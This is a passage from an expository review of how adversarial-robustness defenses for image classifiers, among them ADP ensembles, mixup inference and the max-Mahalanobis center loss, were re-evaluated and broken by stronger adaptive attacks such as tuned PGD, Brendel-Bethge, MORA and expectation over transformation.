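| Brendel-Bethge attack, 20 steps | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size cut the reported accuracy by almost half without any extra gradient computations. Ten steps of 0.3ε can move a pixel value a total of 3ε, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range from −ε to +ε and still correct some steps in the wrong direction.

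Running PGD for more than 250 steps brought no further gain, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that it had converged. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported a robust accuracy of 10%, but new starting points and a different kind of search found adversarial examples within the budget for all the remaining images. A flat curve shows only that more steps of the same search from the same starting point will not help.

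In the original tests, the two attacks that look for the smallest perturbation ran for 1,000 iterations. Tramèr and colleagues considered this on the low side, because both attacks also have to search for a good setting of an internal constant.

Pang and colleagues also proposed using the diversity score to detect adversarial examples with larger perturbations, which this attack did not address. They tested detection on 1,000 normal and 1,000 adversarial images, but the adversarial images came from standard attacks, which do not optimize for a normal score. An adaptive attacker could add the score to the attack objective, so the test gives little information about how well the score detects white-box attacks.

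### The Brendel-Bethge attack

The attack that found the last adversarial examples comes from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) and was not yet available when Pang and colleagues published ADP. Wieland Brendel also co-authored the 2020 study.

PGD starts at or near the original image and moves outwards. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may be far from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

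First, the attack searches along the straight line between the two images for the decision boundary, where the true class and a wrong class are equally probable. It then follows this boundary towards the original. If x is the original image, x̃ the current one and δ the next step, the attack solves

minimize ‖x − x̃ − δ‖

under three conditions. The new image must have valid pixel values, the step must not exceed a set length, and the step must end on the boundary. To estimate where the boundary lies, the attack computes the gap between the log-probabilities of the true and the wrong class, together with the gradient b of that gap, and requires

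gap(x̃) + b · δ = 0

The search ends with the smallest perturbation the attack can find. If its size is within ε, the attack has succeeded.

The gradient is most likely to be informative near the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes nearly equal scores. PGD has to start where the model may be very confident and the gradient may be tiny or misleading. The Brendel-Bethge attack also has only one important setting, the maximum step length. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, making it 100 times larger or smaller made the attack less than 15% worse.

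The attack's improvement over PGD varies by model. Brendel and colleagues tuned both attacks and compared them on 1,000 images per model. On the Mądry lab's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under the new attack. On the lab's MNIST network it was 60.1% and 49.1%, and on an undefended ImageNet network 51.0% and 37.0%. The near-tie on CIFAR-10 fits earlier evidence that PGD is close to the best gradient attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which was not the case for ADP networks.

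Brendel and colleagues started each search from the nearest image that the model assigned to another class. For ADP, Tramèr and colleagues made starting points with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the budget. Almost any ensemble fails against perturbations that large, so the starting points were easy to find. The first run of 20 steps along the boundary succeeded on only some of the images on which PGD had failed, and repeated runs succeeded on the rest.

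### Do diverse members resist attack?

The 0% result shows that the ADP ensemble was not robust, but it doesn't show which premise was wrong. Yang and colleagues tested the link between disagreement and transfer directly. They trained their own ADP ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, took 1,000 test images that all the members classified correctly, and attacked each member separately at ε = 0.03, using 50 steps of PGD and five random starts. Between 60% and 70% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. Even if ADP reduced transfer compared with ordinary training, as Pang and colleagues had found, most of the successful attacks still transferred.

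Yang and colleagues then proposed DVERGE, a defense that aims to keep attacks on one member of the ensemble from transferring to the others. It takes a picture of, say, a ship and alters it slightly until one member's internal features match those for a picture of a dog. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but that member classifies it as a dog. DVERGE then trains the other members to label the picture "ship", so that they learn not to rely on the features that misled the first. The members take turns in both roles throughout training.

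This reduced transfer to between 3% and 6%, so it is a good test of whether low transfer makes an ensemble robust. The figures below are for ensembles of three networks under white-box PGD, averaged over three training runs.

| Training of the ensemble | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
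| DVERGE | 91.3% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |

At ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255, DVERGE had almost eliminated transfer between members, but its accuracy was only 2.2% against an attacker who could see the whole ensemble. Low transfer is therefore not enough to stop such an attacker. Yang and colleagues expected this, because DVERGE spreads weaknesses across the members rather than removing them. They had designed it mainly to resist attackers without access to the ensemble, and it kept 51.0% accuracy at the same budget against adversarial examples made on other networks.

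DVERGE did much better than ADP at ε = 0.01, so low transfer may help when the budget is very small. The comparison isn't clean, however, because DVERGE trains its members on altered images, and in some versions this made the individual members somewhat robust by themselves. It also gives up most of the saving in computation. Training took 10.5 hours, against 11.5 for adversarial training, 2.0 for ADP and 1.0 for an ordinary ensemble. (Pang and colleagues had put the extra training time for ADP at only about 10%.)

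### Attacks from outside the ensemble

An attacker without access to an ADP ensemble can build adversarial examples on other networks. ADP's loss makes the ensemble's members differ from one another, but not from a network that the attacker trains.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer attacks, using ordinary, undefended ensembles as the attacker's models. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image with several methods, and counted an image as safe only if the ADP ensemble classified all 30 correctly. At ε = 0.02, an ensemble of three networks kept 0.6% accuracy. Pang and colleagues had reported 30.4% at the same ε under white-box PGD, which should have been the stronger attack. The networks were different, but the gap is so large that a simple transfer test would probably have revealed in 2019 that the evaluation was weak.

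With eight members and ε = 0.02, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 4.9% under the white-box attack and 0.4% under the transferred examples. Yang and colleagues took this as a possible sign of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues had seen nothing in the loss that would cause masking. They attacked a three-member ensemble, and most of its false robustness is explained by earlier attacks using too few steps and too small a step size. Combining more members seems to make the gradient of their average less reliable.

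Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, gave their attacker slightly more access. The attacker can send images to the defended model and see the predicted labels, but not the weights or probabilities. The attacker labels training images this way, trains a substitute network on them, and uses the substitute to build adversarial examples. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine recent defenses and included ADP because this attack depends on transfer, which ADP was supposed to reduce.

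On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse than a network with no defense. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, it did about the same. These results held when the attacker had anywhere from 1% to 100% of the training images. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain why ADP did worse on CIFAR-10, since its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than the undefended network's. ADP was not unusual in offering little protection, as seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points.

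### Attacking the members by weight

If PGD works poorly against large ensembles, an attack can handle the members separately. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) identified two difficulties for ordinary attacks. First, softmax flattens the gradient of any member that already makes a very confident prediction. Second, diversity training can make the members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel when averaged and leave the attacker with a small or inaccurate gradient.

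MORA weights each member by how easy it currently is to attack and updates the weights at every step, so the attack focuses on the members most likely to change the averaged prediction. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three members out of eight could be enough to fool the ensemble. MORA can also work from the members' logits, which avoids the flattening.

As in the example with three members, a confident minority can outweigh a less confident majority. Suppose three of eight members give 0.95 to a wrong label and 0.02 to the true one, while the other five give 0.20 to the wrong label and 0.70 to the true one. The averages are 0.481 for the wrong label and 0.445 for the true one, so the ensemble predicts the wrong label. ADP may make this easier, because its entropy term is designed to hold down the probability that each member gives to the true label.

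Yu and colleagues attacked ADP, DVERGE, GAL and TRS ensembles of ResNet-20 networks. GAL trains the members to have gradients that point in different directions, and TRS adds a term that makes the loss smoother. The table gives results for eight members on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, under PGD with 500 steps in total and under the strongest version of MORA, which also targets each wrong class in turn.

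| Defense | Clean accuracy | PGD | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 92.5% | 10.8% | 3.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 26.7% | 16.9% |
| TRS | 73.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

MORA also reduced the accuracy of ADP ensembles with three and five members to 0% at this budget. GAL and TRS, which diversify gradients rather than predictions, kept almost no accuracy either, although gradients seem a better target because attackers follow them. Only DVERGE, which trains on altered images, kept a substantial share of its accuracy, but it needed eight members to do so and kept 0.8% with three.

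### Other ways to combine the members

An ensemble can give each member one vote instead of averaging their probabilities. This appears to favour the defender, because the attacker has to fool enough members to change the result and a vote count has no useful gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, an ensemble of this kind with three networks. One used ordinary numerical precision, and the other two stored their weights and internal signals with only two to four bits. The researchers first tried the simplest objective they could think of, averaging the three networks' probabilities and running PGD on the result as if the ensemble did not vote. This objective is not consistent, because fooling two networks is enough to win the vote and optimizing against the third is unnecessary. They planned to improve it if it failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031 in 100 steps, so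 they left it unchanged. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy at the much larger budget of ε = 0.1.

Yu and colleagues compared voting with averaging probabilities and averaging logits. Against PGD with 500 steps, an ADP ensemble of five voting members kept 12.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01, but MORA reduced this to 0.6%. For most of the defenses they tested, averaging logits was the most robust method and voting the least. The choice made little difference for ADP. Even with averaged logits, the three ADP ensembles kept at most about 2% accuracy at ε = 0.01.

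*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), a more recent defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, combined predictions from the intermediate layers of a single network. The network received several noisy versions of each image at different resolutions. Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr broke the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradients, and they used standard adaptive techniques to bring the defense's accuracy far below the reported level.

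## Mixup inference and attacks on a randomized defense

Mixup inference (MI) also averages several predictions, but a single network makes all of them, each from a different blend of the input with another image. Pang and colleagues designed it for networks trained on blended images.

### Mixup training

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends of pairs of images instead of single images. For two random training images xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the blend and its label are

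x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list of numbers, with 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other class. If λ = 0.7, mixing a dog image with a ship image gives a picture in which every pixel is 70% dog and 30% ship, and training pushes the network to assign 0.7 to "dog" and 0.3 to "ship". The trainer draws a new λ for each batch from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, the setting that both Zhang and Pang used for CIFAR-10, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

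The network's output then changes roughly linearly between training images. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's gradients were smaller between them, and that it less often predicted a class that neither image belonged to. Mixup also makes ordinary predictions more accurate. On one 18-layer network, it cut the error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, with almost no extra computation. Mixup became popular, and *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 methods of this kind.

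Zhang and colleagues also claimed that mixup makes networks more robust to adversarial examples. They attacked ImageNet networks with ε = 4/255, and their results depend on the attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the network itself | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten-step attack on the network itself | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Ten-step attack on another network, then transferred | 42.7% | 59.1% |

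Mixup helped against one-step attacks and transferred examples, but an attacker who followed the network's gradient for ten steps fooled it almost every time. Pang and colleagues argued that mixup training is only a passive defense if the network classifies the input as it stands, and that prediction could actively use the network's linear behaviour between images.

### Predicting from blends

MI works in four steps:

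1. Classify the input x in the usual way and note the predicted class.
2. Draw K images s₁, …, s_K from a stored set of clean images.
3. Blend each of them with the input.
4. Run the network F on every blend and average the outputs.

The final prediction is the class with the highest value in

F_MI(x) = (1/K) Σₖ F(λx + (1 − λ)sₖ)

λ is fixed during inference, unlike in training. Pang and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their code for mixup-trained networks and to 0.6 for MI-OL on their strongest network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, K was 15 for MI-OL and 5 for MI-PL, so one prediction with MI-OL takes 16 passes through the network.

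MI-PL draws the other images from the predicted class, and MI-OL draws them from all other classes. A combined variant uses MI-PL to detect whether the input is adversarial, then applies MI-OL if it is and keeps the ordinary prediction if it isn't.

An idealized case shows why the two variants suit different tasks. Suppose a network outputs 1 for the correct class of any clean image and responds to blends exactly as mixup training intends. An attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the network predicts "ship", but the alteration has no effect on blends. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the averaged outputs are as follows.

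| | Clean dog, predicted "dog" | Attacked dog, predicted "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| MI-PL | dog 1.0 | dog 0.5, ship 0.5 |
| MI-OL | dog 0.5, every other class 0.06 | dog 0.56, ship 0, every other class 0.06 |

MI-PL can at best produce a tie on the attacked image, because it blends in real images of ships, the class the attacker chose. But its output for the predicted class stays at 1 for the clean image and drops to 0.5 for the attacked one, so MI-PL is useful for detecting attacks. MI-OL is better at recovering the right answer because it adds nothing to the output for the attacker's class.

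### When blending should help

Pang and colleagues gave two mechanisms by which MI should weaken an attack. First, blending shrinks the perturbation by a factor of λ. Second, the perturbation acts on a random blend instead of the image for which the attacker made it. The second mechanism assumes that adversarial perturbations are local, meaning that they exploit erratic behaviour near one image and lose their effect elsewhere. They concluded that the two mechanisms together raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

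In the idealized case, the condition for MI-OL to help is simple. Let D be the amount by which the perturbation shifts the gap between the true class's output and the wrong class's output on the original image, and let D′ be the average shift on the blends. On the original image the gap starts at 1, so the attack succeeds if D is greater than 1. On the blends, with L classes, the gap starts at

λ + (1 − λ)/(L − 1)

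For ten classes and λ = 0.6 this is about 0.64. MI-OL therefore corrects a successful attack if D′ is less than 0.64.

The first mechanism contributes very little to this. With λ = 0.6, blending reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255, but it also multiplies the image's own pixel values by 0.6, so the perturbation is just as large relative to the image. If the network responds in proportion, D′ is 0.6 × D, and MI-OL corrects only attacks for which D lies between 1 and 1.07. The smaller perturbation contributes nothing to this narrow margin, which exists because one in nine of the images that MI-OL blends in belongs to the true class.

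Suppose the attack leaves the network with 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "ship", so that D = 1.6. Multiplying by 0.6 reduces the shift to 0.96, but the prediction is still wrong. Moving to a random blend would have to remove another third of the shift to correct the prediction.

MI therefore depends mostly on the second mechanism. It may well work against an oblivious attacker, who made the perturbation for one image and not for its blends. But a white-box attacker can make the perturbation for the blends in the first place. Blending is only a weighted sum, so it doesn't hide the gradient:

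∇ₓL = (λ/K) Σₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the k-th blend. The factor λ doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker can't know which images the defender will draw, but can draw others from the same set and look for a perturbation that works on most blends.

### The strongest base network

Pang and colleagues applied MI to several networks. The most robust came from interpolated adversarial training, which Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, had proposed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. Each update has four steps:

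1. Compute the mixup loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the same images with PGD.
3. Compute the mixup loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

Lamb and colleagues compared this with other training methods on CIFAR-10, using a large network and 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
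|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 96.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.7% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 93.6% | 45.1% |

Interpolated adversarial training recovered most of the lost clean accuracy without visibly reducing robustness. The result was less clear on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where robust accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 46.5% for adversarial training.

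The robustness of these networks seems real. Lamb and colleagues attacked a smaller one at ε = 5/255, and its accuracy was 55.0% after 20 steps of PGD and 54.4% after 1,000. Direct attacks always lowered accuracy more than transferred examples did, and accuracy fell to zero at ε = 50/255. The dispute about MI therefore concerns only what it adds to a network that is already fairly robust.

### A gap that was too small

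Without MI, the CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained in this way kept 42.5% accuracy under an untargeted attack. With MI-OL, it kept 63.4% against an oblivious attacker and about 57% against the adaptive attack in the mixup inference paper.

(The instructions for Pang and colleagues' code leave some doubt about the budget. They give it as 8/255 but scale pixel values from −1 to 1, where 8/255 would be only half the usual change. The 42.5% suggests that the budget was the usual one. Lamb and colleagues measured 38.4% and 45.1% on two networks at the usual budget, and half of it should have left well over 50%.)

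Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of the two results with MI because knowing about the defense seemed to gain the attacker only about six percentage points. An attacker who accounts for the blending should do far better than one who ignores it, just as direct attacks on the Mądry lab's adversarially trained network had done far more damage than oblivious ones. The blending is a weighted sum, which should not obstruct a gradient attack.

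Tramèr and colleagues then found that the paper described its adaptive attack in two ways. In the main text, the attacker uses PGD to make several adversarial examples from the same image and averages them, while in the appendix the attacker runs PGD once and estimates the gradient from several blends. The source code used the first method. In the example Pang and colleagues give with the code, PGD takes ten steps and the number of samples ranges from 1 to 30.

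### Averaging perturbations and averaging gradients

The two methods can push a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose the attacker draws three blends, and the gradients for one pixel are +3, −1 and −1. The mean is +1/3, so raising the pixel's value increases the average loss. PGD with averaged gradients raises the pixel's value at every step, up to the full budget of +ε.

If the attacker instead runs PGD on each blend separately, the sign function discards the sizes of the gradients. The three final perturbations are +ε, −ε and −ε. Their average, −ε/3, moves the pixel in the wrong direction and uses only a third of the budget. If the gradients stay constant, the first method raises the average loss by ε/3, while the second lowers it by ε/9.

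Averaging finished perturbations leaves part of the perturbation budget unused, even when most of them point the right way. If two of the three point up and one points down, the pixel moves by only a third of the allowed amount. If 30 perturbations pointed up or down at random, their average would typically be only about 0.18ε. Real perturbations agree more often than that, but extra samples still don't solve the problem, because the average settles at a weak perturbation. An evaluator who saw little difference between 10 samples and 30 could easily conclude that the attack had reached its limit.

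After a few steps, the separate runs also have different altered images, and they may be moving towards different wrong classes. If one run changes the image towards "cat" and another towards "ship", the average of their changes may not make the model predict either class.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). If r stands for the random draw and f_r for the resulting classifier, EOT uses

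∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

The attacker computes all n gradients at the same current image, averages them, takes one step, and then draws new samples. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that, for randomized defenses in general, an iterative attack needs a stable gradient, and that averaging several failed attacks does not provide one.

### The new attack

Tramèr and colleagues started from the released code and the network trained with interpolated adversarial training. They included the blending in the attack and computed gradients through all of it, using as many blends as the defense used for prediction. They ran 50 steps of PGD with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, and drew new images for blending at every step and again for the final test. A pixel can cross the whole permitted range in 16 steps, which leaves 34 for corrections.

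| Setting | Accuracy | Advantage over the network without MI |
|---|---|---|
| Without MI | 42.5% | |
| MI-OL, oblivious attack | 63.4% | 20.9 points |
| MI-OL, original adaptive attack | about 57% | about 14.5 points |
| MI-OL, new attack | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

The remaining 1.4-point gap between 43.9% and 42.5% is weak evidence that MI helps at all. If both figures came from 1,000 test images, as in some of Pang and colleagues' example commands, chance alone could move each by about 1.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues also expected that more steps or repetitions would lower the 43.9% further. The 42.5% is also only an upper limit, though tests by Lamb and colleagues suggest that more PGD steps would not lower it much.

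Tramèr and colleagues remark that they did not need EOT, which is true only in a narrow sense. MI-OL averages 15 random blends for each prediction, so an attack that differentiates the whole defense already averages over 15 draws at every step. EOT would have repeated this for several sets of 15. Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to test whether that makes the attack stronger.

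The attack took a lot of computation, however. With 15 blends and 50 steps, each image needs 750 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with 50 for the same attack without MI. Tramèr and colleagues said they stopped after one run for this reason. A slow defense can therefore look better than it is because evaluators don't have the computing power to attack it for long.

### What the attack left open

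More runs would need careful scoring, because a perturbation may fool a randomized defense once by luck. Suppose ten perturbations each fool the defense 30% of the time. If the attacker tests each one once, there is a 97% chance that at least one appears to succeed, but any that does still fools the defense only 30% of the time. The attacker has to choose the best perturbation on one set of random draws and measure its success on another.

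Tramèr and colleagues also tested the new attack on only one base network. Pang and colleagues had applied MI to networks with plain mixup training too, and that combination was not tested. Its robust accuracy would probably be close to zero, since Lamb and colleagues measured 0.7% for a mixup-trained network, and MI-OL may add as little there as it did to the stronger network.

MI-PL is harder to judge, because its main use is to detect adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues tested only MI-OL. An attacker would need an image that the network misclassifies and whose predicted class keeps a high output when MI-PL blends in other images. One objective can combine both aims, and its gradient passes through the blending as it does for MI-OL. The images that MI-PL blends in even help the attacker, because they belong to the wrong class the attacker wants.

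The combined variant may have the same weakness. If an image gets past the MI-PL detector, the defense keeps the network's ordinary prediction and never applies MI-OL. The attacker then only has to fool the detector and the network without MI. Most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017 failed against such attacks, but nobody has shown that MI-PL fails against them.

### Other defenses that rely on chance

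The evaluation of ME-Net, a randomized defense that deletes pixels at random, had related flaws. ME-Net had withstood PGD attacks with many random restarts, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that restarts are usually not enough if the gradient at each step ignores the randomness. The evaluation also used two attacks that need only the model's scores or labels, but both work poorly when the outputs vary from one query to the next.

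The one speech defense among the thirteen also used randomness. It transcribed the first part of a recording and compared the result with the start of the full transcript, since the two tend to differ when a recording is adversarial. In the version hardest to attack, the cut came at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. Tramèr and colleagues made recordings that passed the check with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75%, and these also passed with cuts at the points in between. The attack always succeeded, and the median change it needed was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no defense.

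Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether attackers need to average gradients. They first tested a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PGD with ten steps and five gradient samples per step succeeded every time. So did PGD with 50 steps and one sample per step, which takes the same number of gradient computations.

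They then repeated five published attacks that had used EOT, this time taking one sample per step and changing the step size and number of steps. All five had originally succeeded on 100% of images.

| Defense | Gradient computations with EOT | Without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Switching off random neurons | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
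| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A detector that adds random noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

(The k-winners-take-all defense is not itself random, but its attackers had averaged gradients too.)

Plain PGD works here because each step uses a new random draw, so an attack with many small steps averages over the randomness. This differs from averaging finished perturbations because each step starts from the image that the earlier steps produced. PGD's success also suggests that the original evaluation of MI could have found the problem without EOT by running one long attack with a new blend at each step, although Gao and colleagues did not try this on MI.

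EOT did help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues tested it on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With heavy noise, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten samples per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one sample per step.

### Why more randomness may not help

Gao and colleagues argue that defenders who respond by adding more randomness face a trade-off between accuracy and protection. Randomly changing the input makes the classifier less accurate, so defenders retrain it on changed images until it gives the same answer with or without the change. The change then stops protecting the classifier because it no longer affects the answer.

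They prove this for a toy problem in which each image is a single number. The numbers have a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1. If the added number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following figures.

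| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct predictions that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense seems to help at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of all images, which never rises above that of the undefended classifier. The random shift has already caused some of the errors that the attacker would otherwise have had to cause. This is a reason to check how papers define robustness before comparing their figures.

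The same pattern appeared with real images. Gao and colleagues used a ten-class subset of ImageNet to test BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations in a row. Attackers had taken three years to break it. The tests used up to six of BaRT's 25 transformations. After fine-tuning on transformed images, the network was more than 90% accurate on clean images, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Randomized smoothing also became easier to attack as the network became less sensitive to the noise.

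MI fits this argument fairly well. The network learns to respond to blended images from mixup training, and averaging over 15 blends makes the prediction stable. Both help preserve clean accuracy but also make the defense easier to attack. However, the proof covers only the toy problem, and unlike the defenses in these experiments, MI chooses the images it blends with the input according to the predicted class.

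According to Gao and colleagues, random changes can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them or can send only a few queries. Randomized smoothing can also support a mathematical guarantee for a given prediction, based on the votes over noisy copies of the input. Gao and colleagues were more cautious about DiffPure, a newer defense that cleans up the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. DiffPure was hard to evaluate fully because it is complex and needs a lot of computation, which had also been the obstacle to running longer attacks on MI.

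## Max-Mahalanobis center loss and the choice of attack objective

The max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss needs only one network and an ordinary prediction step. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a network trained with it classified about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images correctly under white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues removed almost all of this accuracy by directing the attack at each wrong class's center in turn.

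### Preset centers

Most layers of an image classifier turn the image x into a list of d numbers, its features z, and the last layer turns the features into class scores. The MMC loss acts on the features directly. It is half the squared distance between them and the center μ_y of the true class:

L_MMC(x, y) = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

To classify a new image, the network picks the class whose center is nearest to the image's features.

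All the centers lie at the same distance R from the origin, in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two centers are the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. A short algorithm places them one at a time. It chooses the coordinates of each new center so that its inner product with every earlier one is −R²/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes. This works if L is at most d + 1. The squared distance between any two centers is then

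‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² = 2R² + 2R²/(L − 1) = 2R² · L/(L − 1)

The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used R = 10. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centers is 200 × 10/9 ≈ 222, so every pair is about 14.9 apart.

This arrangement puts "cat" as far from "dog" as from "truck". Pang and colleagues thought that acceptable for CIFAR-10 but less so for CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups of five. They suggested placing the centers of related classes closer together and using a softer loss that lets each center move slightly from its preset point, but left testing both ideas for future work.

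### Three related losses

Softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Once the true class has the largest logit, training can always lower the loss by widening its lead. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Features can therefore keep moving outwards instead of gathering around a point. In practice they do not grow without limit, because networks usually contain layers that rescale activations.

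The center loss, which Yandong Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016, has the same formula as the MMC loss, but training keeps recomputing its centers from the features. Used alone, it has a useless solution in which all features and centers shrink to zero. It is therefore combined with softmax cross-entropy, which pushes the classes apart while the center loss pulls the features of each class together. The MMC loss needs no second term because its centers are preset and can't collapse.

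The group's 2018 defense used the same preset centers but put the distances through a softmax:

L₂₀₁₈ = −log [ exp(−½‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−½‖z − μⱼ‖²) ] = −log [ exp(z · μ_y) / Σⱼ exp(z · μⱼ) ]

The two forms are equal because all centers have the same length, so the terms ‖z‖² and R² cancel, leaving an ordinary softmax classifier with fixed weights. In an example with three classes and the true class's center at (10, 0), moving the features from that center to (20, 0) lowers the 2018 loss slightly but raises the MMC loss from 0 to 50.

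The same cancellation applies to the MMC network's decision rule. The nearest center is the one with the largest z · μⱼ, so at test time the network is still a linear classifier on top of its features. Each class's region is an unbounded wedge of the feature space, and the training examples occupy only a small part of it.

### The sample-density argument

Pang and colleagues based their argument that tight clusters should resist attack on a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training data than learning an accurate one. Because collecting more images is expensive, Pang's group proposed packing the features of the existing images more densely, so that every image would have enough neighbours for robust learning. They defined the sample density near a point as the number of training images whose features fall in a small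 region around it, divided by the region's volume.

For the MMC loss, the images of class k with loss c lie on a sphere around their center. Theorem 2 of the MMC paper gives the density there as

density ∝ N_k · p_k(c) / c^((d−1)/2)

N_k is the number of training images in the class, and p_k(c) describes how often a loss of c occurs among them. The density grows very fast as the loss falls. With 101 features, halving the loss multiplies it by 2⁵⁰ if p_k stays the same. (The proof multiplies the sphere's surface by the change in loss, but the shell's thickness is that change divided by √(2c), so the exponent should be (d−2)/2. With many features this makes little difference.)

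For softmax losses, Pang and colleagues derived an approximate density that depends on the number of class k images that share the same runner-up class. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that number averages about 500, compared with 5,000 per class for the MMC loss.

The weak point is the step from density to robustness. The theorem describes where the features of clean training images lie, but an attack's success depends on how far the features move when the pixels change, which the density doesn't limit. Suppose we take any undefended classifier that labels all its training images correctly and add a final step that replaces its output with the center of the predicted class. Every training image then sits exactly on its center, so the MMC loss is zero and the density is infinite. Every adversarial example that fooled the old classifier still fools the new one. A real network's output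 can't jump from one center to another, but it can change steeply enough to come close.

Dense clusters don't help detect an attack either, because an adversarial image can land in the dense region around a wrong center. Pang and colleagues suggested that the loss value would reliably measure how uncertain a prediction is, but they note in their appendix that an attack aimed at a target center can produce images that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence.

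The theory behind the 2018 defense has the same gap. Pang, Du and Zhu showed in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* that their linear classifier has the best robustness if its input follows a particular distribution, with one round cluster at each preset center. Pang, in *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, a set of slides, gives the expected distance from a point in one cluster to the decision boundary with another as

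√(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + ½Δ · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)]

Here Δ is the distance between the two centers relative to the clusters' spread (the Mahalanobis distance that gives the defense its name), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For well-separated clusters, the distance to the boundary is very nearly Δ/2, so the best arrangement makes the smallest Δ as large as possible. If R is 10 and the spread is 1, the distance to the boundary is about 7.5. But this distance is measured in feature space, because the classifier's input is the features. The theorem doesn't determine how far a change of 8/255 per pixel value can move the features.

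Tramèr and colleagues remark that most of the MMC paper's theory has little to do with the defense, and that an attacker doesn't always need to follow the theory.

### The original results

Pang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The targeted attack aimed at one wrong label per image.

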